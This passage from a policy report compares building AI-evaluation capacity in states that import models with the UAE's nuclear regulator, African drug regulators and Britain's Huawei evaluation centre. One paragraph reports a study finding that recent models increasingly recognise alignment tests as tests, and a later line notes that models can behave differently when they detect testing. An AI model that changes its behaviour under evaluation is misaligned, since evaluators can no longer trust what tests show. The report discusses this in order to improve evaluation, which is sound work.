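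The paper concedes that later designers would know that a bomb is possible and roughly how hard it is to make. They could also borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work, and they might find a simpler route to a crude weapon. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment that gives some support to this last point. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew little about nuclear weapons to produce a credible design using only unclassified information. They succeeded, but they didn't have to build the bomb, which takes much of the skill.

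In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis reaches the more moderate conclusion that a country without the tacit knowledge to build such weapons will fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but probably won't have to give up. The extra time still matters a good deal, since Dennis reports that American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer.

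A much shorter break could do harm in AI evaluation, because tests go out of date quickly. A team that stopped work for a year might remember everything it knew and still be unable to test current models.

### How far AI evaluation resembles these crafts

Like a measurement of Q, a test of what a model can do tends to give too low a result. Leaked answers or a lenient grader can make a score too high, but most faults, such as a broken tool or a confusing prompt, make it too low. In the national institutes' first joint test, for example, about three-fifths of the mistakes that Singapore first recorded on school maths were the testers' rather than the model's. On a reading test, the model also gave about a third fewer wrong answers with refined instructions than with basic ones.

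Those tests date from 2024 and consisted of short questions. Long tasks probably leave more room for error. If a fault in the test blocked one step in twenty at random, a perfect agent that needed 32 steps to cross a network and could never retry would succeed only 19 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 32). Real agents often recover, so the loss would be smaller, but a tester who looked only at the final score would still underestimate the model.

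Testing a model is harder than testing sapphire in one respect, because a model can react to being tested. METR's *Notes* describe a study from November 2026 in which AI agents examined 19 tests of models' alignment and 36 tests of their capabilities. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Building an environment that a model takes for real is also a craft, because the builder has to work out which detail gives it away.

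But much of a test is software, which is easy to copy. A tester in Nairobi can download the same prompts, settings and tools that a tester in London used, whereas the Glasgow physicists could not learn the right amount of grease from a book. Newcomers can also download the complete record of each run, and studying it is something like watching an expert work, as the Glasgow physicists watched Chekhov. AI agents can write much of the code for a new test.

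Equipment has replaced skills like this before. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. Something similar may happen with routine AI tests, where free software such as Inspect has already removed much of the labour.

The comparison with PCR is limited because the chemistry of DNA stays the same, while a new model appears every few months and instructions that suit one model may not suit the next. An exact copy of a test also repeats the original's mistakes, such as the misnamed file in one of the joint hacking tests. Copying is a good way to repeat an established test, but it helps much less when a tester has to decide whether a surprising score reflects the model or the test, which is the part of the work most like measuring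 sapphire.

### Whether AI agents can replace scarce evaluators

An importing state with few testers might hope that AI agents could supply this judgement too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best models succeed half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Much of evaluation is work of this kind, such as setting up a simulated network or writing the program that scores each run.

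Agents can also help the staff an institute already has. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI help, the study shows the benefit of a better model but not how much AI helps compared with working without it.

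An institute would gain less than that, because its testers also do other work. If such programming took up half of their time and the rest went no faster, they would work about 1.3 times as fast overall. South Korea's six testers could then do the work of nearly eight.

Models are much weaker at designing tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff are professional evaluators and may have high standards, so they might have rejected a human beginner's designs too. But this is the most direct evidence on whether agents can replace experienced evaluators, and for now it suggests that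 they can't.

The research group Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had scored 65 per cent on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, but none of the six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, had trouble picking out the key findings and relied on their first attempts. The Glasgow physicists also tended to settle too early before they worked with Chekhov.

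If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 points from one version to the next, so this weakness may not last. A small institute can probably now manage with fewer programmers than AISI needed in 2023. It still needs people who can choose a threat worth testing and tell when a score is wrong.

Testers learn by running tests, so if agents do all the routine runs, the institute's new staff won't get the practice they need to check the agents. Each new tester could run a few evaluations by hand and read the failed attempts, even when an agent could do the work faster.

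### Testing a model with another from the same company

A state that imports its AI models will usually import its testing agents too. Suppose a ministry wants to check a Claude model without relying on Anthropic's word, but uses another Claude model to write the tasks, run them and grade the answers. Anthropic's training will then have shaped both the product and the test.

The two models may well have the same blind spots. If neither has learned to recognise a certain kind of fraud, one won't write a test for it, so the other's failure to spot it won't be detected. Grading is also a concern, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. That doesn't prove that a model also favours related models, and the size of any such bias is unclear, but it is a good reason to check.

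The company also keeps control of the testing agent. Its filters may block requests to help write a hacking task, and the company may be able to see the test questions in its logs. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a ministry using one to test the other would have lost both on the same evening.

An open-weight model from a different company, running on the state's own machines, would solve the problem of control but only partly solve the problem of blind spots, since developers train their models on much of the same text. The state would still need people to mark a sample of the answers. They could also mix in, say, twenty answers they had already judged dangerous and count how many the grader missed.

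## The United Arab Emirates: a nuclear regulator for imported reactors

The Glasgow physicists learned from one visiting expert, but the United Arab Emirates needed dozens and kept some for more than a decade. When it published its nuclear energy policy in April 2008, it had no power reactors, no company to run them and no nuclear regulator. Less than twelve years later, its Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) licensed the first of four South Korean reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast.

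Much of the early history comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, which reviews national regulators when their governments ask. Thirteen experts from twelve countries carried out its first full review of FANR, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011).

### How long the regulator had to learn

| Date | Step | Time since the founding law |
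|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2009 | A federal law creates FANR | – |
| 27 December 2009 | The Emirates choose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors | 3 months |
| 17 July 2012 | FANR's board approves the construction licence for units 1 and 2 | 2 years 10 months |
| 17 February 2020 | FANR issues the operating licence for unit 1 | 10 years 5 months |

FANR had less than three years to prepare for its first major decision, and it nearly met the owner's timetable. The Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), the state company that owns the plant, had planned to pour the first concrete on 1 July 2012. The main document in ENEC's application was 9,000 pages long, according to *FANR Licencing/Inspection of the Construction of a Nuclear Facility in the UAE* (Viktorsson, 2012), a presentation by the regulator's deputy head.

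By then FANR had practised on easier decisions. In February 2010 it took 26 days to license the search for a site, a decision that did not require it to judge whether a site was suitable. That July it allowed the manufacture of parts with long delivery times, such as the reactor vessel, and preparatory work that did not affect nuclear safety.

### Foreign staff, contractors and a Korean review

FANR recruited its senior staff mainly from countries with mature nuclear regulators, and by late 2011 its specialists were of 22 nationalities. Its board decides on licences, and the law reserves seats on it for citizens. So foreigners did much of the analysis, but Emiratis made the final decisions. Two foreign directors general, William Travers and then Viktorsson, ran the regulator until June 2026. *UAE President appoints Hamad Al Kaabi as Director General* (Al Amir, 2026) describes their Emirati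 successor as a long-time architect of FANR.

FANR also hired three consortia of American and European contractors to do half the work of reviewing the construction licence application, or about 18 person-years. The whole review therefore took roughly 36 person-years, which would occupy South Korea's six AI testers for six years. FANR divided the application into seven packages and gave each one a leader from its own staff and a counterpart from a contractor. The contractor drafted the assessment, and the FANR leader checked the draft and decided which questions to send to ENEC.

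The IAEA reviewers approved of this arrangement as long as FANR could act as an "intelligent customer", one that knows enough to judge the work it buys. FANR had about 30 technical reviewers for a single reactor design, while the EU AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people for all the major AI models.

FANR saved a lot of work by using a reference plant, a plant of the same design that another regulator has already assessed. Barakah's was Shin Kori 3 and 4 in South Korea, which was still under construction. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), the South Korean regulator, gave FANR its evaluation reports and answered questions about why it had accepted particular points.

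FANR then sorted the sections of ENEC's application by whether it could adopt KINS's conclusions. It could do so if Korean requirements met its own, KINS had explained its technical reasoning, and nothing important to safety had changed. About 60 per cent of the sections qualified. FANR and its contractors independently reviewed the rest, which covered major contributors to risk, new findings since the Korean approval, and conditions specific to the Emirates, such as sandstorms, the temperature of the cooling water and a 50-hertz power grid.

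The Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, after KINS had finished its review and less than three months after ENEC applied. It raised new questions about floods and power cuts, so FANR told ENEC to carry out the "stress test" that European regulators had designed. ENEC agreed to add waterproof doors, longer-lasting batteries and connections for pumping in water from outside. Viktorsson notes that the changes were similar to those at the Korean plant, so FANR's request may have added little to what Korea was already doing.

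A design review cannot show whether the parts delivered are genuine. After South Korea's nuclear programme had trouble with counterfeit parts, FANR ran special inspections at Barakah and at suppliers' sites. It had found no counterfeits by April 2016, according to the trade journalist Thomson.

Meanwhile the country was training its own specialists. A scholarship programme run by FANR, ENEC and Khalifa University had 166 students by 2011, some of them studying in the United States, France and Britain. Graduates had to work for FANR or ENEC for five years, more than twice as long as the fixed terms at Britain's AISI. FANR and ENEC offered comparable employment terms, so ENEC could not simply outbid its regulator for staff. At FANR, each young Emirati engineer had a mentor and a work plan. Experienced inspectors took one or two learners with them to inspect hospitals and other users of radiation.

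### Citizens and foreigners on the staff

The figures below come from the IAEA, Thomson, Emirates 24/7, TRENDS MENA's *Emiratis make up 74% of Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation workforce* and Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026). The numbers of foreign staff are estimates calculated from the percentages, except for 2016.

| Year | Total staff | Emirati share | Foreign staff |
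|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 128 | 53% | about 60 |
| 2016 | 202 | 62% | 77 |
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | about 82 |
| 2022 | 248 | 74% | about 64 |
| 2026 | 245 | 79% | about 51 |

FANR grew more slowly than planned. In 2011 it expected to have more than 220 people by the end of 2012, but it had 202 in April 2016.

The share of citizens on FANR's staff rose steadily, but the number of foreigners also rose until at least 2018, not long before the first reactor started. For most of its first decade, FANR was adding Emiratis rather than replacing foreigners with them. The overall share also overstates how much of the technical work Emiratis did. In 2016 foreigners held 43 per cent of posts in the operations division, which does the regulating, but only 17 per cent in administration.

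### What the reviewers criticised

The 2011 reviewers called the high proportion of expatriates at FANR a "vulnerability". Most Emirati staff were in entry-level jobs and had no relevant experience, many posts were vacant, and FANR risked depending too much on a few key people. The reviewers wanted targets for moving citizens into senior technical posts, but thought replacing every foreigner was neither realistic nor desirable.

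They also found weaknesses in how FANR worked. It had no explicit procedure for supervising consultants during inspections, and it had approved the installation of a radiotherapy machine before anyone had physically inspected the site. The early approval suggests that the reactors may have been drawing FANR's attention away from its other duties.

The reviewers also noticed that KINS appeared to be providing a service to ENEC, and they warned FANR about conflicts of interest. Their own team was somewhat conflicted too, because one member worked for KINS and the subjects he covered included FANR's review of the construction application, which relied on KINS's work.

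A second team came in early 2015 and found that FANR and the government had dealt with 43 of the 48 findings. According to the IAEA (2015), the country still needed a policy on nuclear waste, and FANR needed a system of fines to strengthen its enforcement powers. The IAEA carried out eleven major reviews of the country's nuclear programme in a decade, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *FANR issues operating license for Unit 2 of Barakah Nuclear Power Plant*.

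These reviews are better evidence than the regulator's own annual reports, because outsiders interviewed its staff and went with them on inspections. But the IAEA (2011) does not regard its peer reviews as inspections or audits. In ten days a visiting team can find out whether FANR has a sound procedure for checking a safety calculation, but it would have much more trouble telling whether the checker missed an error.

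### The three-year delay

ENEC had planned to start unit 1 in 2017 but announced a delay that year. NucNet's *UAE regulator conducting rigorous and stringent reviews* (2020) gives several reasons for the delay: time for international assessments, more practice for the plant's staff, and lessons from Shin Kori 3. The builders finished the reactor in March 2018, but it then stood without fuel for nearly two years.

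It isn't clear how much of this delay FANR caused. It received the operating application in March 2015, and by the time it issued the licence it had carried out more than 185 inspections and asked for about 2,000 further pieces of information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. But the operating company was also not ready. An ENEC factsheet shows that FANR certified the first group of reactor operators only in July 2019, sixteen months after the builders finished, and the last of the initial 72 in January 2020.

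FANR had also required the company to prepare a report on its readiness to operate. An IAEA team praised this requirement in 2018, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes UAE nuclear infrastructure review* reports, and told ENEC and the operating company to be ready to operate before loading fuel. FANR therefore probably did not impose the whole delay, but it withheld the licence while a finished reactor, one of four in a $24.4 billion plant, produced no electricity. When IAEA reviewers asked in 2011 what would happen if safety and the timetable conflicted, FANR's managers answered that safety would come first, and their later conduct is consistent with that.

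### What the regulator could do alone in 2020

When the first reactor started, FANR could probably inspect the plant and certify its operators without much outside help. It had trained its own inspectors, and five of them were living or working at the site full-time in 2016. Judging from the 2,000 requests, it could also find gaps in a long application, though contractors may have drafted some of those requests, as they had for the construction licence.

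The evidence is weaker for the safety analysis of the reactor itself. FANR had never had to do all of this analysis alone, because it had KINS's reports and the contractors. In 2016 it was running a project to identify the staff and skills it would need in order to rely less on outside technical support. There seems to be no published figure for how much of the operating review it still outsourced. The evidence suggests that by 2020 FANR could direct such an analysis and judge the result, but had not shown it could produce one unaided.

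About a third of its staff were still foreign, so the regulator still relied partly on foreign expertise. But some of the foreigners had stayed long enough to pass on knowledge they could not write down. Viktorsson was there from at least 2012 until 2026. Denis Winter dealt with the IAEA's reviewers in 2011 and was still at FANR eight years later, when Al Saadi and Winter (2019) described how it had assessed the plant's security for the first operating licence.

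Emiratis have since taken over more of the work. Aletihad reports that by February 2026 they made up 78 per cent of the nuclear inspectors, and that FANR was advising Bangladesh on its controls over nuclear imports and exports. Young staff still learn some of the more specialised skills from foreigners. Al Mheiri (2024) writes in *Young Talents in the UAE's Regulator* that her training included French courses on the computer codes used to simulate reactors. In August 2025 the IAEA was still encouraging FANR to have experienced staff share more of their knowledge with newer colleagues, according to Gulf Today's *FANR shows UAE's leadership in nuclear knowledge management* (2025).

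### Where the comparison with AI fails

A regulator can spend years studying a reactor because the design will still be in use when it finishes. The Barakah design was developed in Korea from an American one, and the licence for unit 1 lasts 60 years. What FANR's staff learned about that unit also helped them with the other three. FANR took almost nineteen months to review the construction application, whereas in 2026 Anthropic released three models of its Mythos class in less than five months. AI models, unlike reactors, can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

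An importing state could still adapt the idea of a reference plant. A ministry might accept AISI's findings on how well a model attacks computer networks, and test for itself how the model performs in local languages, with the ministry's own tools, and after any changes the developer has made since AISI's test. But FANR had KINS's reports and could question KINS about them, whereas most ministries see only what AISI publishes. The ministry would also need the developer to disclose what had changed, and would have to decide again for each new model which findings to accept and which tests to run itself.

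FANR had much stronger legal powers than most AI institutes do. Nobody may build or run a reactor in the Emirates without its licence, and the operator must give it any information it needs, including suppliers' commercial secrets. A reactor also stands on the regulator's own territory, whereas most people use frontier models hosted in data centres abroad. A government can ban the service, but neither AISI nor South Korea's institute can stop a release.

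South Korea had good reason to make FANR's work easier, because a very large export would have failed if FANR had refused the licence. KINS supplied documents, training and help with inspections at Korean factories. But South Korea's stake in the sale also created a possible conflict of interest, making KINS's review less impartial than one from a country with nothing to sell. AI developers have less to lose in any one small market, and in 2026 the exporter's government twice restricted foreign access to their best models.

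The Emirates were also rich. One per cent of the price of the Barakah plant would fund AISI for more than two and a half years. FANR's board had approved a plan to raise most of its budget from licence fees, but an AI institute that licenses nobody can't raise money this way. The nuclear industry also had plenty of experienced people to hire, so FANR could recruit staff who had spent their careers at other regulators, and it could base its rules on American and international ones. By contrast, few people anywhere have evaluated frontier models for even five years, so a rich state that hired thirty of them would take many from the institutes whose results other importers use.

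Some of FANR's methods cost much less. A poorer state could require students on AI scholarships to work for its institute for five years, and have one of its own staff work through each evaluation with the hired contractor.

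## Drug regulators that judge medicines made abroad

The Emirates could afford to hire dozens of experienced regulators for a single reactor design. Drug regulators in Africa have much less money and far more products to judge. In 2023 Tanzania's regulator approved 359 generics, which are copies of existing medicines. The World Health Organization (WHO) has spent years helping such regulators improve and has a detailed method for measuring their progress.

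### How WHO grades a regulator

WHO began assessing vaccine regulators in 1997 and later merged several assessment methods into one, the Global Benchmarking Tool. The tool examines a country's regulatory system as a whole and eight separate functions. *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool* (Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues, 2020) lists these as approving products, monitoring side effects, checking what is on the market, licensing businesses, inspecting them, testing samples in a laboratory, overseeing clinical trials, and clearing individual batches of products such as vaccines ("lot release").

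These functions break down into 268 requirements, which assessors rate on a four-step scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". A regulator first grades itself. An international team trained by WHO then checks the grades and may observe the regulator's staff during an inspection. The regulator and WHO use the results to draw up a plan for fixing the weaknesses.

The overall result is one of four maturity levels. The counts below come from the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025).

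| Level | WHO's description | Countries in WHO's African Region, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist | 37 |
| 2 | An evolving system that performs essential functions only in part | 1 |
| 3 | A stable, well-functioning and integrated system | 7 |
| 4 | Advanced performance and continuous improvement | 0 |
| No data | – | 2 |

A regulator's overall level is that of its weakest function, so one that reviews applications expertly but rarely looks for fake medicines on sale stays at level 2 or below. According to WHO (2026), a country at level 3 can evaluate products before they are imported, make independent decisions based on science, and detect safety problems after products go on sale.

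The assessors watch inspectors at work, which makes it harder for a country to pass by isomorphic mimicry, copying the outward form of a good regulator. But they mostly examine whether a regulator has sound systems and uses them, not whether each of its decisions was right. WHO also coaches the regulators it grades, which gives it some reason to be generous. It has recently set up a group of independent experts to check whether the findings support each promotion, according to *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*, a WHO press release published on WebWire in August 2026. WHO can also reassess a country. South Africa first reached level 3 for vaccines in 2022, and WHO confirmed in August 2026 that the country had kept that level, according to its regulator, SAHPRA (2026).

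*A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa* (Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo, 2026) reports that by October 2025, WHO-led teams had placed 19 regulators worldwide, nine of them in Africa, at level 3 or 4, the top two levels. Kazakhstan reached level 3 in April 2026 and Mozambique in August, so the total is at least 21 if none has dropped out. Many rich countries are missing from this count because WHO recognises their regulators through a separate list of 39 authorities. A broader estimate by Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues, which also drew on older assessments, put 50 of WHO's 194 member states at the top two levels in 2020.

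### Tanzania's route to level 3

In December 2018 Tanzania became the first African country that WHO confirmed at level 3. In the first half of that year, WHO had helped the mainland and Zanzibar agencies assess themselves and then formally evaluated them. It asked for changes, and at the last assessment the mainland agency met every requirement for level 3. The assessment covered only medicines and imported vaccines, so the team left out lot release and used 251 detailed requirements.

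Those months were only the final stage of some years of improvement at the agency. Other countries give a better idea of how long the whole process takes. Ghana took six years to rise from level 1 to level 3, which it reached in 2020, and Zimbabwe took three, from 2021 to 2024, according to Sathguru's *Africa's Regulatory Transformation* (2026). This consultancy blog post is not a strong source, as it also says Zimbabwe reached level 4, which WHO's August announcement does not mention. In Mozambique, a new authority replaced the pharmacy directorate after a WHO assessment in 2016, as Club of Mozambique reports, and reached level 3 ten years later.

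Zimbabwe's regulator had been reviewing medicines jointly with neighbouring countries since 2013, so its progress from level 1 in three years is less impressive than it looks. Its reviewers already had plenty of experience in 2021, and it may have been at level 1 because one or two other functions had been neglected.

The best figures on Tanzania's staff and money date from after its promotion. *Regulatory Performance of African National Medicines Regulatory Authorities* (Owusu-Asante, Darko and colleagues, 2025) compared six African regulators at level 3. Most of its authors work for these regulators, and most of the data come from questionnaires that the regulators filled in themselves. Tanzania had the fewest staff for its population, at 1.76 per million people, compared with 30 in Egypt. Tanzania has more than 60 million people, so that would mean somewhat over 100 staff, about half as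 many as the Emirates' nuclear regulator employs.

The Tanzanian government pays 12 per cent of its regulator's budget, and most of the rest comes from fees that companies pay when they apply to sell a product. The South African government pays 70 per cent of its regulator's budget, and the Zimbabwean government pays nothing. Fees keep a regulator funded if the finance ministry loses interest, but they also make the regulator depend on the companies it judges.

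African regulators have had a lot of outside help. Some trained their reviewers with WHO and the British and German regulators, and all six in the study send staff on placements to other authorities. Between 2018 and 2024, WHO's African office helped train at least 673 people from 39 countries.

The six regulators reported similar obstacles: too few competent reviewers, too little money for review sessions, badly prepared applications and too little expertise in biological medicines. Most reviewers in African agencies are pharmacists, who can usually judge a generic medicine. Judging one with a new active ingredient also requires someone who can interpret animal studies, and Owusu-Asante and colleagues suspect that Africa has too few of them. Their table shows no approvals of new active ingredients in Tanzania in 2023, although they describe the data as unavailable in the text.

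Tanzania copes with its workload partly by holding review sessions every two months with outside experts. It reviewed its 359 generics in an average of 85 days each, well within its target of 240 working days. Level 3 doesn't guarantee such speed. In the same year, shortly before its promotion to that level, Zimbabwe took an average of 31 months to review a generic in full, about twice its target.

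### Losing trained reviewers

Regulators in southern Africa struggled to keep their staff long before WHO introduced its current tool. *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency*, a study of their joint scheme, describes poor retention as a problem they shared before 2013. WHO's African office was still urging governments to attract and retain regulatory staff in 2025. But figures on how many reviewers leave each year, or where they go, are hard to find, so the size of the problem is unknown.

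A simple calculation shows why the figure would be worth having. If a regulator trains the same number of people every year and the same share of them leaves every year, its trained staff eventually levels off at:

trained staff = people trained per year ÷ share who leave per year

The 673 people supported by WHO average about two and a half per country per year. If a tenth of them left each year, each country would eventually have about 25, and if a fifth left, 12 or 13. These rates are hypothetical, and not all of the 673 were reviewers. But halving departures has the same long-term effect as training twice as many people, and may well cost less. If everyone left after two years, the length of the fixed terms at Britain's AI Security Institute, each country would never have more than five.

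Neighbouring regulators can also fill gaps in each other's expertise. A small regulator that loses its only specialist in biological medicines can still use a report by another country's specialist, if the two regulators have an arrangement for sharing reports.

### How ZaZiBoNa shares the work

Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia set up such an arrangement in October 2013 and named it ZaZiBoNa, after the first two letters of each country's name. It now covers all 16 members of the Southern African Development Community. Nine are active members, which means they can review applications and inspect factories.

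Suppose a company wants to sell a malaria medicine in Zambia and Zimbabwe. It applies to both countries at once and pays a fee to each. A joint review requires applications to at least two countries. Reviewers from one country, called the rapporteur, examine the application first, and reviewers from a second country, called the co-rapporteur, check their work. Reviewers from all the active members then discuss the report. According to *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*, they produce a shared assessment with a recommendation and one list of questions. WHO checks the quality of the reviews.

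The group can't approve the medicine, because no regional law gives it that power. Zambia and Zimbabwe each decide for themselves, and Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo stress that each remains legally responsible for its decision. One could approve the medicine months before the other, or reject it for a reason that applies only in that country.

By December 2021, ZaZiBoNa had assessed 333 applications, with a median time of 12 months to a recommendation (*Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency*). Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo compare this with the 650 days that some national procedures take. The comparison somewhat overstates ZaZiBoNa's speed, because countries still have to make their own decisions after the recommendation before anyone can sell the product.

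ZaZiBoNa is also small, handling about 40 applications a year. Tanzania, one of its active members, approved more generics in 2023 than the scheme had assessed in eight years. In Zimbabwe, joint reviews led to 11 per cent of new registrations in 2017 and 2019 and only 4 per cent in 2018, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*. Funding is one constraint. WHO's African office reports that joint assessments in the region are irregular because they depend on donors. The African Medicines Agency, which began full operations in October 2025, may eventually provide a more stable base, but it needs an estimated $100 million for its first five years.

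AI safety institutes have mostly used their joint tests to compare methods so far, but they could divide the work as ZaZiBoNa does. One institute could test a new model for several countries, a second could check its work, and each government could draw its own conclusions. The institutes would have to work much faster than ZaZiBoNa does.

### Does reliance stop regulators from learning?

ZaZiBoNa's members review products together, but a regulator can also use an assessment it had no part in, a practice called reliance, which comes in degrees. In a "verification", the regulator mainly checks that a product is the same as one that WHO or a trusted regulator has already approved. In an "abridged" review, it studies some parts of the application itself and accepts the other authority's findings on the rest, much as the Emirates' nuclear regulator did with South Korea's review.

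Owusu-Asante and colleagues give South Africa's average times for each kind of review in 2023:

| Kind of review | New active ingredients | Generics |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 243 working days | 240 working days |
| Abridged | 102 working days | 232 working days |
| Verification | 32 working days | 146 working days |

Reliance seems to have saved a lot of time on new medicines, but for generics an abridged review was barely faster than a full one. The products differed from row to row, so part of the gap may reflect how difficult they were to review. The times also include waiting as well as work.

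The obvious objection is that people who only read other people's conclusions don't learn to reach their own, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity predicts. A regulator that had stopped doing its own reviews might miss a trusted authority's mistakes, and would have to wait for that authority's decisions. WHO did not approve an mpox vaccine for international procurement until September 2024, nearly two years after Europe and North America had begun using it.

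Supporters of reliance reply that a small regulator can't review everything, and should spend its time on risks that nobody else will check. *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health*, a review focused on Africa, considers it neither feasible nor necessary to fully and independently review every product that a trusted authority has already assessed. A review done in Europe can't show whether the tablets in a Dar es Salaam pharmacy are genuine. In surveys in 2019 and 2020, WHO collected 1,700 samples of medicines in Africa. Laboratories fully tested 437 antibiotics and malaria drugs from these surveys and found quality problems in 190. The 437 may not be typical of what patients buy, but even a much lower rate would justify moving some reviewers from paperwork to checking medicines on sale.

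It is less certain that regulators use the time they save this way. In WHO's African Region, 46 of the 47 countries can assess a product's quality, but only 25 regularly check all kinds of medical products on sale. A government could easily treat reliance as a reason to employ fewer people.

Joint reviews partly answer the objection, because people learn by taking part in them. Zimbabwe's regulator has used them as training, particularly in assessing active ingredients and biological medicines. South Africa's regulator plans to use joint reviews and placements abroad so that it can do more assessments itself. These are the regulators' own accounts. A better test would be to give their reviewers an application with a known flaw before and after a year of joint work. Still, a reviewer who defends a draft report to colleagues from eight other countries gets much more practice than one who receives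 the finished version.

Tanzania maintains its reviewers' skills in a more labor-intensive way, by giving a full review even to medicines that WHO has already assessed. Several of the other regulators only verify them. Fully reviewing every such product is probably wasteful for an agency with so few staff, but reviewing a handful each year and comparing the results with WHO's would keep reviewers in practice and show them their mistakes.

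African regulators are starting to rely on each other as well as on WHO and rich countries. In February 2025 those at level 3 signed an agreement to accept common applications and evaluate them in the same way, according to *African Medicines Agency Debuts at the African Union Summit* by GIZ, the German development agency, which supported the agreement. A regulator whose neighbours use its reports has a good reason to keep its own reviewers.

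### Making a vaccine in Cape Town

Tanzania learned to judge imported vaccines without having to show that it could oversee their manufacture. A centre in Cape Town set out to learn how to make them. WHO set up the centre during the COVID-19 pandemic to help low- and middle-income countries produce mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus.

The American company Moderna, which had developed one of the first such vaccines, did not help. But the genetic sequence of its vaccine was public, and the hub could draw on scientists at South African universities. In early 2022 Afrigen, the company at the centre of the hub, used the sequence to make its own candidate in the laboratory. It had to work out the manufacturing methods itself, and it had no clinical trials to show that its version was safe and effective. This is a partial exception to Harry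 Collins's finding that none of the laser builders he studied succeeded from written sources alone, although Afrigen's scientists already had much of the relevant experience.

A candidate made in small quantities is still far from a vaccine that a health service can buy. The July 2025 report from WHO's African office mentions the hub as a way to spread manufacturing skills but lists no approved vaccine from it.

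A manufacturer also needs a good regulator at home. Under WHO's existing rules, a vaccine maker can apply for the approval that UN agencies look for only if its own country's regulator oversees vaccine production well enough. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo found that only two of the 14 African countries with vaccine manufacturing plans, Egypt and South Africa, met this condition. The hub is therefore in one of the few African countries from which a new vaccine could reach the world market. Elsewhere, a government could pay for a factory that couldn't apply for this approval until the country's regulator improved.

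Drug regulators can require companies to submit evidence about their products, which gives them a large advantage over anyone trying to copy one. Afrigen had to work from what Moderna and others had made public. All six regulators in Owusu-Asante and colleagues' study require a complete application in a standard five-part format, including the evidence on quality, safety and effectiveness, before they will assess a medicine. A company that wants to sell in Tanzania has to supply this material even though Tanzania could not make the product itself. Most AI safety institutes cannot require developers to hand over comparable material, so their position is closer to Afrigen's than to a drug regulator's.

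## The UK's Huawei evaluation centre, and vendor agreements with governments today

Tanzania's drug regulator gets most of its money from the companies whose medicines it judges. Britain relied even more heavily on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. From 2010 Huawei owned and paid for a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, whose staff looked for faults in its products on behalf of the British government. AI companies now offer governments credits, training and help with testing, so the centre's record is useful evidence of what a vendor-funded team can do.

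### How the centre began

In 2003 BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, told officials that Huawei was interested in its £10 billion network upgrade. The two companies signed a contract in 2005. *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, found that officials did not raise the security question with ministers until 2006. The government had a legal power to intervene, but officials thought using it would do too much damage to trade, diplomacy and the public finances.

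Other operators then bought from Huawei. In 2010 the government proposed a testing centre, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened that November. By January 2013 it had 22 British staff, and its director, a former official of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, controlled its hiring and budget. But Huawei did not start releasing the code the team needed until March 2012, and two of the five operators that used Huawei's equipment did not use the centre.

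The committee thought that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted GCHQ to employ the centre's staff. Kim Darroch, the UK National Security Adviser, disagreed in his review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone Huawei did not employ. Taxpayers might also become liable for losses if GCHQ stood between Huawei and its customers. Darroch therefore recommended that the staff stay at Huawei, but that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior managers and chair a new oversight board.

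The board first met in 2014, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair and other members from government and the telecoms operators. It worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed. GCHQ's role later passed to its new National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

### Staff and workload

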